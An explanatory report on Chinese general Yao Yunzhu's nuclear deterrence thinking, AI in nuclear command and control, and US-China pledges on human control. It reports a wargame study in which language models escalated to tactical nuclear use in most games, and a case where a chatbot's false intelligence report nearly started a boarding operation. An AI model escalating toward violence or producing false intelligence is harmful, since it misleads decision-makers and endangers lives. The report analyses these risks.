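# Yao Yunzhu on artificial intelligence, nuclear command and strategic stability

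## Who is Yao Yunzhu, and what is Yao's view of nuclear weapons?

Yao Yunzhu is a retired major general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, who writes on nuclear weapons and on military relations with the United States. She spent many years at the Academy of Military Science, a PLA research institute, and directed its Centre on China-America Defence Relations. She specialises in deterrence, which means keeping an opponent from attacking by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh any gain from the attack.

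Governments and researchers disagree about how far to use artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that detect a nuclear attack and transmit the order to respond. Yao has said little publicly about AI. At the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, she said that using machines in combat makes war easier, as Huang reported in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*. In 2021 she called for shared rules on military technology in an essay for China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries. She has said much more about nuclear weapons.

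### Career and standing

Yao joined the PLA in 1970 and later earned a doctorate in military science and wrote a book on American deterrence theory, according to *YAO Yunzhu* (2025), a profile from Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies. Her essays reflect this training, explaining Chinese policy in American vocabulary. A Carnegie Endowment publication cites her as an example of Chinese experts who adopted that vocabulary because misunderstandings kept arising in talks about doctrine.

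She also took part in those talks. Track II dialogue is the diplomatic term for unofficial talks among scholars, former officials and retired officers of different countries. Track 1 means official negotiation, and Track 1.5 falls between them, with serving officials attending in a private capacity. In *Taking Stock*, Roberts (2020) counts 22 US-China meetings on nuclear policy between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Yao presented a paper at the first Hawaii meeting in August 2005 and wrote the Chinese retrospective of the series for Roberts's volume. By her account, the agenda widened from nuclear doctrine to space, cyber and AI, and then relations soured. The US sponsor formally ended the series in March 2020.

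Yao's statements are not Chinese policy. The Hawaii participants spoke as observers of their governments, and the Arms Control Association's *Chickens Talking With Ducks* describes a Chinese military textbook that treats nuclear policy as a matter for the political leadership, not the missile force. Yao has also distinguished an officer's views from policy. According to the journal *China Security*, another PLA major general, Zhu Chenghu, spoke bluntly to journalists in July 2005 about nuclear use in a conflict with the United States. In a footnote to her Hawaii paper, apparently about Zhu, Yao calls a recent statement by one officer "purely a personal view".

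The same discount applies to Yao and other retired figures. In 2021 Sha Zukang, a former disarmament ambassador, urged Beijing to review its no-first-use pledge, as Zhou reported in *China should 'fine-tune' nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure, ex-diplomat says*. The government then restated the pledge in a position paper, which Liu covered in *China backs 'no first use' nuclear policy, calls on nations to cut warhead stockpile*. Yao's essays are best read as an insider's explanation of why the official policy makes sense. Her military career ended in 2016, so the essays are not evidence of what planners have decided since.

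### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders detect an attack, decide, and order or withhold nuclear use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the decision to use a nuclear weapon as the end of a long process that runs through many connected systems. Reduced to its main steps, the process looks like this:

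| Step | What happens | Where software could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellites and radars pick up what may be missile launches | Telling a launch from a fire, a test or noise |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading | Combining sensor data with intelligence and estimating the odds of an attack |
| Leader | The head of state or supreme command consults advisers and decides | Summarising the crisis, drafting or ranking options |
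| Order | Commanders send a coded order, and the forces check that it is genuine | Routing and authenticating messages, matching weapons to targets |
| Launch crew | Crews prepare and fire the weapons | Firing without a crew |

Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and analysis that detect and assess a possible missile attack. In China the order comes from the Central Military Commission, the top military authority. The government's November 2025 white paper, in the text China Daily carried, calls the command of nuclear forces "highly centralized".

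Much of the public debate concerns a human in the loop, a requirement that a person make or approve a decision before a system acts on it. Even under such a rule, a president could personally make a decision based on false information, without knowing that an AI system had helped to produce it. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. He expects it to be worst when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. As of September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but he thought AI was almost certain to spread through adjacent intelligence and conventional systems.

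The time available depends on policy. Under launch on warning, a state launches a retaliatory strike after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. Shanahan notes that the whole sequence may then have to fit into minutes. In other situations leaders may have days or weeks. Chinese policy, as Yao describes it, allows more time than launch on warning.

### A small force that strikes second

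Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged no first use, meaning that it will not use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them. Yao discusses this most fully in her 2005 Hawaii paper, "Chinese Nuclear Policy and the Future of Minimum Deterrence", which appeared in Cossa, Lavoy and colleagues (2006), *U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogue*. According to Yao, much of the rest of China's nuclear policy follows from that pledge.

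A state that has given up striking first can only threaten to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It cannot use them to win a battle or halt a conventional invasion. American theorists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades an attacker that the attack will fail, from deterrence by retaliation, which persuades the attacker that the response will hurt too much. Yao places China in the second camp. Because retaliation has to cause pain, China targets what the enemy values rather than the enemy's missiles. The threat of a few such strikes is frightening enough that more weapons do not bring proportionally more deterrence. The Chinese phrase for this is *jinggan youxiao*, "few but effective". Yao accepts the Western label "minimum deterrence" with some reluctance because it suggests a number. She cares more about whether the force can survive, whether retaliation is assured and whether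 the enemy believes in it.

She also argues that the pledge serves China's own interests. The most likely war between China and the United States is one over Taiwan, and in 2005 Yao argued that nuclear threats would be useless to China there because it "can hardly make such threats credible" against the United States, which had the stronger arsenal and could dominate any escalation. At best, China could cancel out American nuclear weapons by making the consequences of using them too severe.

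Yao said at a Carnegie conference in April 2013 that the Chinese arsenal needs survivability, the capacity to penetrate defences, and a deterrent threat. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Understanding China's Nuclear Arsenal* (2013) records the remark, along with her view that a small force under a no-first-use pledge needs some secrecy. She had gone further in July 2009, when she told a US Strategic Command symposium in her speech *China's Perspective on Nuclear Deterrence* that China relies on uncertainty more than any other nuclear state does. An opponent who does not know how many missiles China has, or where they are, cannot be sure of destroying them all. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) calls this "first strike uncertainty" and adds that it must be high enough to deter.

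In Yao's view, two American programmes threatened this arrangement. *China Will Not Change Its Nuclear Policy* (Yao, 2013) names missile defences, which could intercept the few Chinese weapons left after a first strike, and long-range conventional weapons, which could destroy Chinese nuclear forces without a nuclear attack. The conventional weapons pose a problem for the pledge to answer only nuclear attack, because they could destroy China's arsenal without the pledge ever permitting China to use it. Yao acknowledged that people in the Chinese media were calling for a change of policy on these grounds, but she wanted to keep the pledge and relieve the pressure on it through dialogue, a no-first-use agreement among all nuclear states and binding legal limits on nuclear use.

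The larger aim is strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for an advantage in arms. One part of this is crisis stability, which depends on whether a crisis pushes either side to use nuclear weapons first. When the Obama administration used the term "strategic stability" about China, Yao (2010), in *A Chinese Perspective on the Nuclear Posture Review*, read it as a sign that Washington accepted mutual deterrence as a fact, though she wanted limits on capabilities to back the words. In her 2020 retrospective, she noted that Americans used the term to mean crisis and arms-race stability, while the Chinese side meant something closer to the general balance of military power.

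### Why waiting shifts the worry from speed to survival

A state that plans to launch on warning must detect the incoming missiles, confirm the attack, wake the leader, get a decision and deliver the order before the warheads arrive. If it is too slow, it may lose its missiles on the ground, but if it launches on a false alarm, it will have started a nuclear war, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Every minute saved by faster sensors or software therefore matters a great deal to such a state.

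The other state plans to absorb an attack before responding, so a false alarm doesn't force it to fire. Explosions would confirm a real attack, and the surviving forces could answer hours or days later. Roberts recalls that the Chinese experts in the early meetings were not troubled by America's far larger arsenal, since they trusted Washington to believe that China would retaliate, even if not promptly.

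What the second state buys in time it pays for in exposure, because its weapons must ride out the strike. A small sum shows how much depends on this. Let *N* be the number of warheads, *s* the share that survives the first strike and *D* the number that missile defences then stop. The number that arrive is

*N* × *s* − *D*.

In an invented example, a country with 200 warheads, a 10 per cent survival rate and an opponent whose defences stop 15 would get five through. With 2,000 warheads and the same survival rate and defences, it would get 185 through. Defences that have little effect on a large arsenal can therefore stop most of the surviving warheads in a small one. This is why *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, written by a Chinese expert for Brookings, ranks missile defence as what alarms Chinese specialists most. The formula is not Yao's,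 but two of her three requirements, survivability and penetration, correspond to its *s* and *D*.

The way China stored its warheads fitted this logic. For decades it kept them at central sites, away from the missiles, so units would have had to fetch and fit them before firing. Mount (2024) calls this practice a costly signal of commitment to no first use, because it slowed a strike and left the force easier to destroy. Many mobile units still work this way, but the United States believes that part of the force is now at higher readiness and that new silo and submarine weapons will probably be ready to launch on warning.

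Warning is useful even to a country that waits, because a day's notice lets mobile launchers leave their bases and leaders reach shelter. Surviving missiles are of no use if nobody can reach their crews, so Yao's 2021 essay lists preventing cyberattacks on NC3 among the things the two countries should discuss. Shanahan also infers that AI that could reliably find mobile launchers and submarines would directly reduce *s*, an implication absent from Yao's nuclear essays. An opponent's software may therefore be a bigger danger to a force built to strike second than the slowness of that force's own software.

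### Can anyone check the pledge?

All this assumes that China means its no-first-use pledge, and no inspector can verify what a government would do in a war it was losing. American participants in the dialogues complained that the pledge lacked operational detail and could be interpreted flexibly. Doubts grew in April 2013, when a Chinese defence white paper omitted the pledge for the first time. Within a week, Yao replied that the paper had a new, thematic format, that its description of the missile force still referred only to deterring and answering nuclear attack, and that President Hu Jintao had reaffirmed the pledge a year earlier. China Daily, a state newspaper, reprinted her essay as *No first use of nuclear weapons*. James Acton, whose article had prompted hers, was not satisfied. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), he pointed out that Beijing had repeated the pledge in virtually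 every nuclear document and speech since 1964, and that it was also missing from a recent speech by Xi Jinping to the missile force.

Yao gave a better reply in 2020, in her chapter for Roberts. She wrote that no first use guides and limits the size of China's nuclear force, which weapons China develops, and how the military deploys and maintains them. On this view, outsiders can assess the policy by looking at the weapons themselves, without having to guess China's intentions, because a small arsenal with its warheads in storage is poorly suited to a first strike. She reported that the American team eventually stopped questioning whether the policy was authentic but still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances.

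The evidence has become less favorable to Yao's reply since she wrote it. Pan Zhenqiang, another retired PLA general whom Mount quotes, argued in 2018 that China would have to expand its arsenal greatly before it could abandon the pledge. China now has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026). In 2005, Yao had described the open question as whether China needed a two-digit or a three-digit number of warheads.

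Growth alone does not prove a change of policy. Yao said in 2005 that better missile defences might force China to recalculate how many weapons it needed for the same retaliation. The sum above supports this, because *N* has to rise if *D* rises or *s* falls. A bigger arsenal is therefore consistent with either a changed or an unchanged policy. Readiness and storage practices would be better evidence, but China keeps them secret, with Yao's approval, so any restraint in them cannot reassure countries that are unable to see it.

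China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that a mutual no-first-use treaty could meet American and European concerns about credibility, much as Yao proposed in 2013. Ji (2026) reports in *Responsibility, consistency, transparency at heart of nuclear policy* that China restated its own pledge in April 2026. A treaty would bind more states, but without some way to check where the warheads are and how quickly they could be launched, it would be no easier to verify than China's existing pledge.

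## What has Yao said about AI and war, and does it hold for nuclear crises?

Yao has said far less about AI than about nuclear weapons. Her known remarks on AI are two quoted sentences and a paraphrase in Huang's report from the Xiangshan Forum, apparently the October 2019 meeting. Yao said that AI can make weapons more precise or speed up decisions. She added that replacing soldiers with machines might make combat more acceptable, because fewer people would die, but that "in the same way it also makes war easier". Huang also paraphrases her as saying that AI was making conflicts more likely, which is a little stronger than her quoted words.

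None of this concerns nuclear weapons, and no other argument by Yao about AI has come to light. Others were already writing about AI and nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman, a researcher who spoke at the same forum and shared Yao's concern, edited *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019), a collection of East Asian views for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

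Two arguments about nuclear crises start from what Yao said. One extends her point about casualties, and the other concerns the speed of decisions. Her remark gives the second argument very little support, because she mentioned faster decisions as a use of AI and did not call them a danger.

### Would cheaper wars mean more nuclear crises?

The argument about casualties has five steps, and Yao's remarks cover the first three:

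1. Governments hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die.
2. Machines that replace soldiers reduce those deaths.
3. Governments that have such machines will therefore go to war more readily.
4. A conventional war between nuclear-armed states can escalate to nuclear use.
5. More wars between such states therefore mean a greater risk of nuclear use.

The first step is weakest where nuclear weapons are involved. A leader thinking about a war over Taiwan has to consider the possible loss of cities as well as troops, and replacing troops with robots does not reduce the risk to cities. The step is more plausible for small clashes. A government might send drones to harass a ship when it would hesitate to send a crew. But the other side may also find it easier to hold back after losing a drone than after losing a pilot.

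It helps to separate two quantities. Let *f* be the yearly chance of a war between two nuclear powers and *q* the chance that such a war turns nuclear. The yearly risk of nuclear use by this route is

*f* × *q*.

As an invented example, suppose *f* is 1 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, which makes the risk 0.1 per cent a year. If uncrewed weapons double *f* and *q* stays the same, the risk doubles to 0.2 per cent. But if they also make wars easier to stop, so that *q* falls to 4 per cent, the risk drops to 0.08 per cent. Yao's claim is about *f*, so she could be right about war even if the nuclear conclusion is wrong.

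Some Chinese scholars also doubt the claim about *f*. Jia and Wang (2020) discuss how AI changes the form of war in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*. They argue that AI improves individual weapons, lets forces fight as decentralised networks, and speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They conclude that this strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers, does not affect stability based on nuclear deterrence, and helps to preserve a fragile balance. A state that expects to lose a conventional war has less reason to start one. Their analysis is qualitative, though, and the conclusion depends on AI helping defenders at least as much as attackers.

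More recent Chinese writing casts doubt on their claim that nuclear stability stays unaffected. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies in which researchers warn that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on US military AI and strategic stability, argue that the American programme makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and crisis escalation more likely.

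This is a reason to expect *q* to rise. In a conventional war, drones and satellites searching for ordinary targets would also come across mobile nuclear launchers, and the side losing its launchers might feel pressure to use them while it still could. This mechanism is closer to Yao's 2013 complaint about long-range conventional weapons and doesn't depend on sparing soldiers. It is a better reason to worry than her remark about casualties.

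### Does faster software leave leaders less time?

The argument about speed is that AI makes a false alarm more likely to lead to a launch, because it lets armed forces decide faster and people need time to recognise a false alarm. As it stands, this conclusion does not follow, because the missile's flight time sets the deadline, and software that analyses the data sooner leaves more of that time for thought.

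Let *T* be the time from launch to impact, *a* the time needed to detect and assess the attack, and *o* the time needed to send the order and fire. A leader who wants to launch before impact has

*T* − *a* − *o*

in which to decide. Take a 30-minute flight, 8 minutes for assessment and 7 for the order, again as an illustration. The leader has 15 minutes. If AI cuts the assessment to 3 minutes, the leader has 20.

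The argument works only if something uses up the time saved by faster assessment. Military planners could do so by shortening the launch schedule to match. An opponent could also do so by acquiring the means to strike with less warning, which reduces *T*. Chinese researchers appear to fear a fast opponent. Stanciuc quotes two from Yao's former academy, who wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from "the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less".

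That would be a 10- to 20-fold reduction. The figure is a forecast about another country's procedures. A state facing missiles that take half an hour to arrive would gain little from deciding in 90 seconds. Such speed would be more useful against a target that may soon move, such as a mobile launcher that a satellite has just found. The figure therefore makes most sense as an expression of fear that Chinese forces might not survive.

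Leaders can also run short of time when no missile has been launched. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (September 2026) reported a warning from members of a US-China dialogue that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

### The same false alert under two policies

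The best-known false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites signalled five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile exhaust.

Imagine a similar alert in a country that uses AI to combine its sensor data. The software has never processed this pattern of light, and it reports an attack with 95 per cent confidence. The one radar that could check the report is out of service. The timings are the same as in the example above, with the faster assessment.

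| Minute | Launch on warning | Waiting for impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Software reports five incoming missiles | Software reports five incoming missiles |
| 3 to 23 | Officers brief the leader and look for a second source, but find none | Officers do the same, while leaders take shelter and mobile launchers leave their bases |
| 23 | The leader must order a launch or risk losing the missiles in their silos | The leader has no launch decision to make |
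| 30 | Nothing lands, but if the leader gave the order, the country has started a nuclear war | Nothing lands, and officers start looking for the fault |

AI gave five extra minutes to the leader operating under launch on warning, but they made no difference because there was no independent evidence to collect. With a working radar, the extra time might have been decisive. The value of the time saved therefore depends on whether the country has separate sensors that do not fail in the same way, and whether officers consult them before looking at the software's estimate.

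Under launch on warning, a leader who doubts an alarm can still decide to wait, as Petrov in effect did, but must accept that the silos may be lost if the doubt is wrong. Under the waiting policy, no one needs the courage to make that choice. But waiting has its own dangers. Launchers leaving their bases can look like preparations for an attack, and the opponent may be using software to monitor them. If the alarm is real, the country loses whatever the first strike destroys, perhaps including its leaders.

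If China launched nuclear weapons on a false alarm, it would also break its no-first-use pledge without anyone in Beijing intending to.

### What the simulations and experiments measured

The most widely reported evidence on AI in nuclear crises comes from a King's College London study published in February 2026. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy there, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model chose from a scale of actions from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare.

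AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, says that models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". That wording can mislead because the figure is the share of games that included nuclear use, not the share of decisions. The games averaged about 16 turns. If the chance of nuclear use were the same on every turn and independent of earlier turns, a chance of about 17 per cent per turn would lead to nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That rate is still alarming, but it would not mean that a model nearly always chooses nuclear weapons.

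GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more in games with a known final turn. This is the result most relevant to speed, although the deadline limited the number of turns and did not reduce the model's time to think. The result shows that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another, which anyone testing such a system for military use would need to know.

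The study provides little evidence of how a real launch system would behave, because nobody died in the games, the models had sole control of their side, and their developers have since replaced them. The findings are more relevant to AI that supports nuclear decisions, perhaps by summarising a crisis or ranking a leader's options, a role Shanahan expects to grow. If such a model is biased towards escalation and staff tend to accept its advice, the bias will affect the decision even if a person approves every step.

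In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how strongly people tend to defer to automated advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training matters and that a brief introduction to a system may be worse than none. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results cannot be used to estimate a warning crew's error rate.

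A real case from spring 2026 is more informative about how false information gets into a military. During the war with Iran, people across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which summarises their story, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when an analyst at a special operations command discovered that AI had generated the report. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war".

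People made every decision in the episode, which did not involve missile warning. As in the Petrov case, somebody questioned the report before anyone acted on it. Preparing to board a ship took long enough to allow this. The episode also shows that nuclear powers could come into conflict because people trusted the output of a colleague's ordinary analysis tool, even without robots or a faster chain of command.

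### Could AI improve warning and protect the missiles?

There is a serious case that AI could reduce nuclear risk. Shanahan notes that many experts who worry about AI in nuclear command also see benefits in some settings, including better early warning and more consistent detection and tracking of an adversary's systems. Software that could recognise sunlight on clouds would have prevented the 1983 alarm.

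AI could reduce false alarms and still increase mistaken launches if it leads people to trust the warning system more. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 false alarms over a very long period and that leaders would act on one of them, causing one mistaken launch. Now suppose that AI removes 90 per cent of the false alarms, but officers trust the new system so much that leaders act on one in 50 of the rest. The remaining 100 alarms would then cause two mistaken launches. If leaders still acted on only one in 1,000, the expected number would be 0.1. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. False alarms of this kind are rare, so there are few examples from which to train the software or estimate how people respond to it.

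AI might also help a retaliatory force reach its targets. American software that finds launchers would leave China with fewer warheads after a first strike. But Stanciuc reports that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences, which would let more of the surviving warheads get through. If both sides improve at the same rate, the balance may not change much. But neither side can see the other's software, and cautious planners will assume the opponent is ahead.

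Another reason for optimism is that the dangers of AI are well known, so leaders may decide to keep it out of early warning and strike decisions. But a rule that covers only nuclear systems would not apply to the chatbot report about the Chinese ship, which came from intelligence work.

Chinese specialists have argued over the same issues. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, reports that as AI models improved, Chinese experts identified opportunities to use them in nuclear command, control and communications and discussed the weaknesses of doing so. It points out that a state can use AI for anything from processing early-warning data to autonomous targeting and still keep people in the decision. The experts worry more broadly that AI-enabled cyber and conventional weapons threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces.

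SIPRI (2026) finds that Chinese experts worry about weaker deterrence, escalation and arms races even as China pursues capabilities similar to the American ones. Ding and Jiang recommend that China build up its own AI-enabled forces and also push for global rules on them. The debate remains unsettled, and in July 2026 participants in a Tsinghua University discussion were still asking whether AI would strengthen strategic stability or make miscalculation more likely (Tsinghua CISS, *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*, 2026).

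### China's move toward launch on warning

The protection that waiting gives against a false alarm weakens as China acquires the ability to launch on warning.

Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and command chain are better evidence of the change in its doctrine than its growing number of warheads. The US Defense Department's December 2025 report on the Chinese military says that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. If the missile's flight took 30 minutes, roughly 26 would remain after the alert. A country that planned to retaliate only after being hit would still want some warning, but would have less need for it to be this fast.

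The silos are evidence for the same conclusion. China has built about 320 of them in its northern deserts, according to the New York Times report that Stanciuc summarises. A silo cannot move, and an opponent can find it on a satellite photograph without AI, so its missile is safe from an accurate strike only if it is launched before the strike arrives. But China may have built the silos partly to make an attacker use up warheads, in which case some could stay empty or ride out the attack.

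In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that the expansion continues an old pattern: since the 1960s, the size and shape of the force have followed the leadership's view of who the main adversary is. This reasonably explains why China wants more warheads now that the adversary is the United States. It does not show that China will keep them at the old, slow state of readiness, because a country can change the point at which it would fire without changing its strategic purpose.

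China's fear of American AI and its move toward launch on warning may also be connected. If Chinese planners believe that AI will let the United States find and destroy most of their missiles, launching on warning will seem safer than waiting. China would then depend on its own warning software, and any mistake would have to be caught before launch. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how far this reasoning has driven the change, since missile defences and conventional weapons would also encourage it.

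China can set different launch policies for different parts of its nuclear force. Mobile launchers and submarines can still wait before firing, and if enough of them would survive an attack, a leader who doubts an alarm can risk losing the silos rather than launch. The danger from faster software therefore depends heavily on how confident Beijing is that these mobile forces would survive. American AI that finds them would weaken that confidence and make a Chinese launch on a false alarm more likely, even if China put no AI into its own chain of command.

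## What have China and the United States since said about human control of nuclear weapons?

China and the United States have both promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises cover different steps between the first sensor reading and the launch. Their one joint pledge specifically about nuclear weapons covers the decision to use them.

### The road to a joint statement

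In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel advising the US government, recommended that nuclear states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted Washington to discuss AI and crisis stability with Moscow and Beijing. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this recommendation and the main official statements since. The Chinese government warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*.

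The Biden administration promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France had jointly made a similarly worded pledge two months earlier.

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, invited China and Russia to make a matching declaration on human control of nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May but issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans spoke of Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions.

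Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement had no legal force, did not define human control and provided no way to check compliance. It required little of either side, since neither appears to have planned to let a machine make that decision. Its main value is that it gives later negotiators agreed wording to build on.

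### What each text covers

The US Congress adopted its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear use, but it does not ban any particular system.

China submitted its views on military AI to the United Nations in 2025 and published a white paper on arms control that November. In the white paper, the government called for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control, but that sentence does not mention nuclear weapons specifically.

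In May 2026 the Trump administration renewed the American pledge in its report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It promised that a person would stay in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president and for carrying out decisions to start or end nuclear use.

| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Biden administration policy | Informing the president and carrying out the decision |
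| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Joint political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | US law, worded as policy | Carrying out the president's decision |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Chinese government policy | "Relevant weapons systems" in general |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Trump administration policy | Informing the president and carrying out the decision |

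The two American policy statements include the word "informing", so they at least touch on early warning, intelligence analysis and advice, which all inform a president. The joint statement leaves these out, so China has not promised the United States anything about the software that Chinese leaders might rely on when deciding.

The two American versions also differ slightly. The 2022 wording requires a person for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The 2026 wording omits that phrase, so on a strict reading one person somewhere in the process would satisfy the requirement. The omission may be only an editing change.

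### Three Trump-Xi meetings in 2026

After President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The announcement gave no details of the agenda, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy from aisafetychina. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors.

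China and the United States do not appear to have renewed their nuclear statement at the meeting. The newsletter mentions the 2024 agreement as background but reports no new one. The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, includes the Trump administration's NPT report of May 2026 but nothing from the summit. The association also found no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to apply the principle of human control.

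Bessent expected the dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about 18. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York at which the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on the subject. Days later, Xi visited the White House, where the two governments agreed to hold another exchange and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

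Even the two countries' summaries of this agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese called them the AI dialogue and put the exchange "in November 2026". The Chinese summary also included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan reads as an echo of the 2024 statement. The sentence is broader than that statement and much vaguer, since it could apply to a chatbot as well as to a missile.

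The dialogue had met once by December 2026, if the New York talks count, but it is unclear whether the November session took place. On 24 November, a picture caption in Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the session as planned for that month.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. His reported remarks did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely be a major military action.

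Taken literally, this is weaker than the 2024 statement, because a person can be "involved" in a decision that a machine makes. But it would be unwise to read too much into an interview answer, and there is no agreed text to check it against. According to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account contains nothing about military decisions. As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

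### A human decision that software has shaped

Suppose American and Chinese ships exchange fire near Taiwan, and satellites then show 12 Chinese mobile missile launchers leaving their bases. An AI system estimates an 80 per cent chance that they are preparing to fire. A second system condenses 400 intelligence reports into one page for the US president. It leaves out an analyst's note that the same launchers left their bases during an exercise last year and then returned. A third system drafts three responses, all assuming that an attack is coming, and ranks a limited nuclear strike first.

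The president reads the page and questions the advisers, who have read the same page. The president then orders the strike, officers check that the order is genuine, and crews carry it out.

The United States has kept to the 2024 statement because a person made the decision, and it has complied with section 1638 because people executed the order. The American promise about "informing" the president looks more demanding, but an officer might satisfy it by approving the one-page summary without having read the 400 reports.

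The US Defense Department's 2012 definition of a human in the loop, which the Arms Control Association quotes, requires a person to select targets and authorise the weapon to engage them. That makes sense for a drone that could otherwise choose its own target, but it provides no test of human control when a person relies on a summary written by software, where the danger lies in what the software omitted.

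A more useful rule might require at least one adviser to work from the original reports and brief the president separately. That would take time, which a president facing a real attack may not have. But in this example no missile is in the air, and the launchers may have left their bases only to avoid being destroyed there.

### Could wider pledges or red lines close the gap?

Other forms of nuclear arms control have weakened. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on other AI or nuclear matters.

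Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wants to build on the 2024 statement, partly by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and taking the principle of human control to the United Nations. Much of this would formalise what governments already say. All five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have made some commitment to it, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

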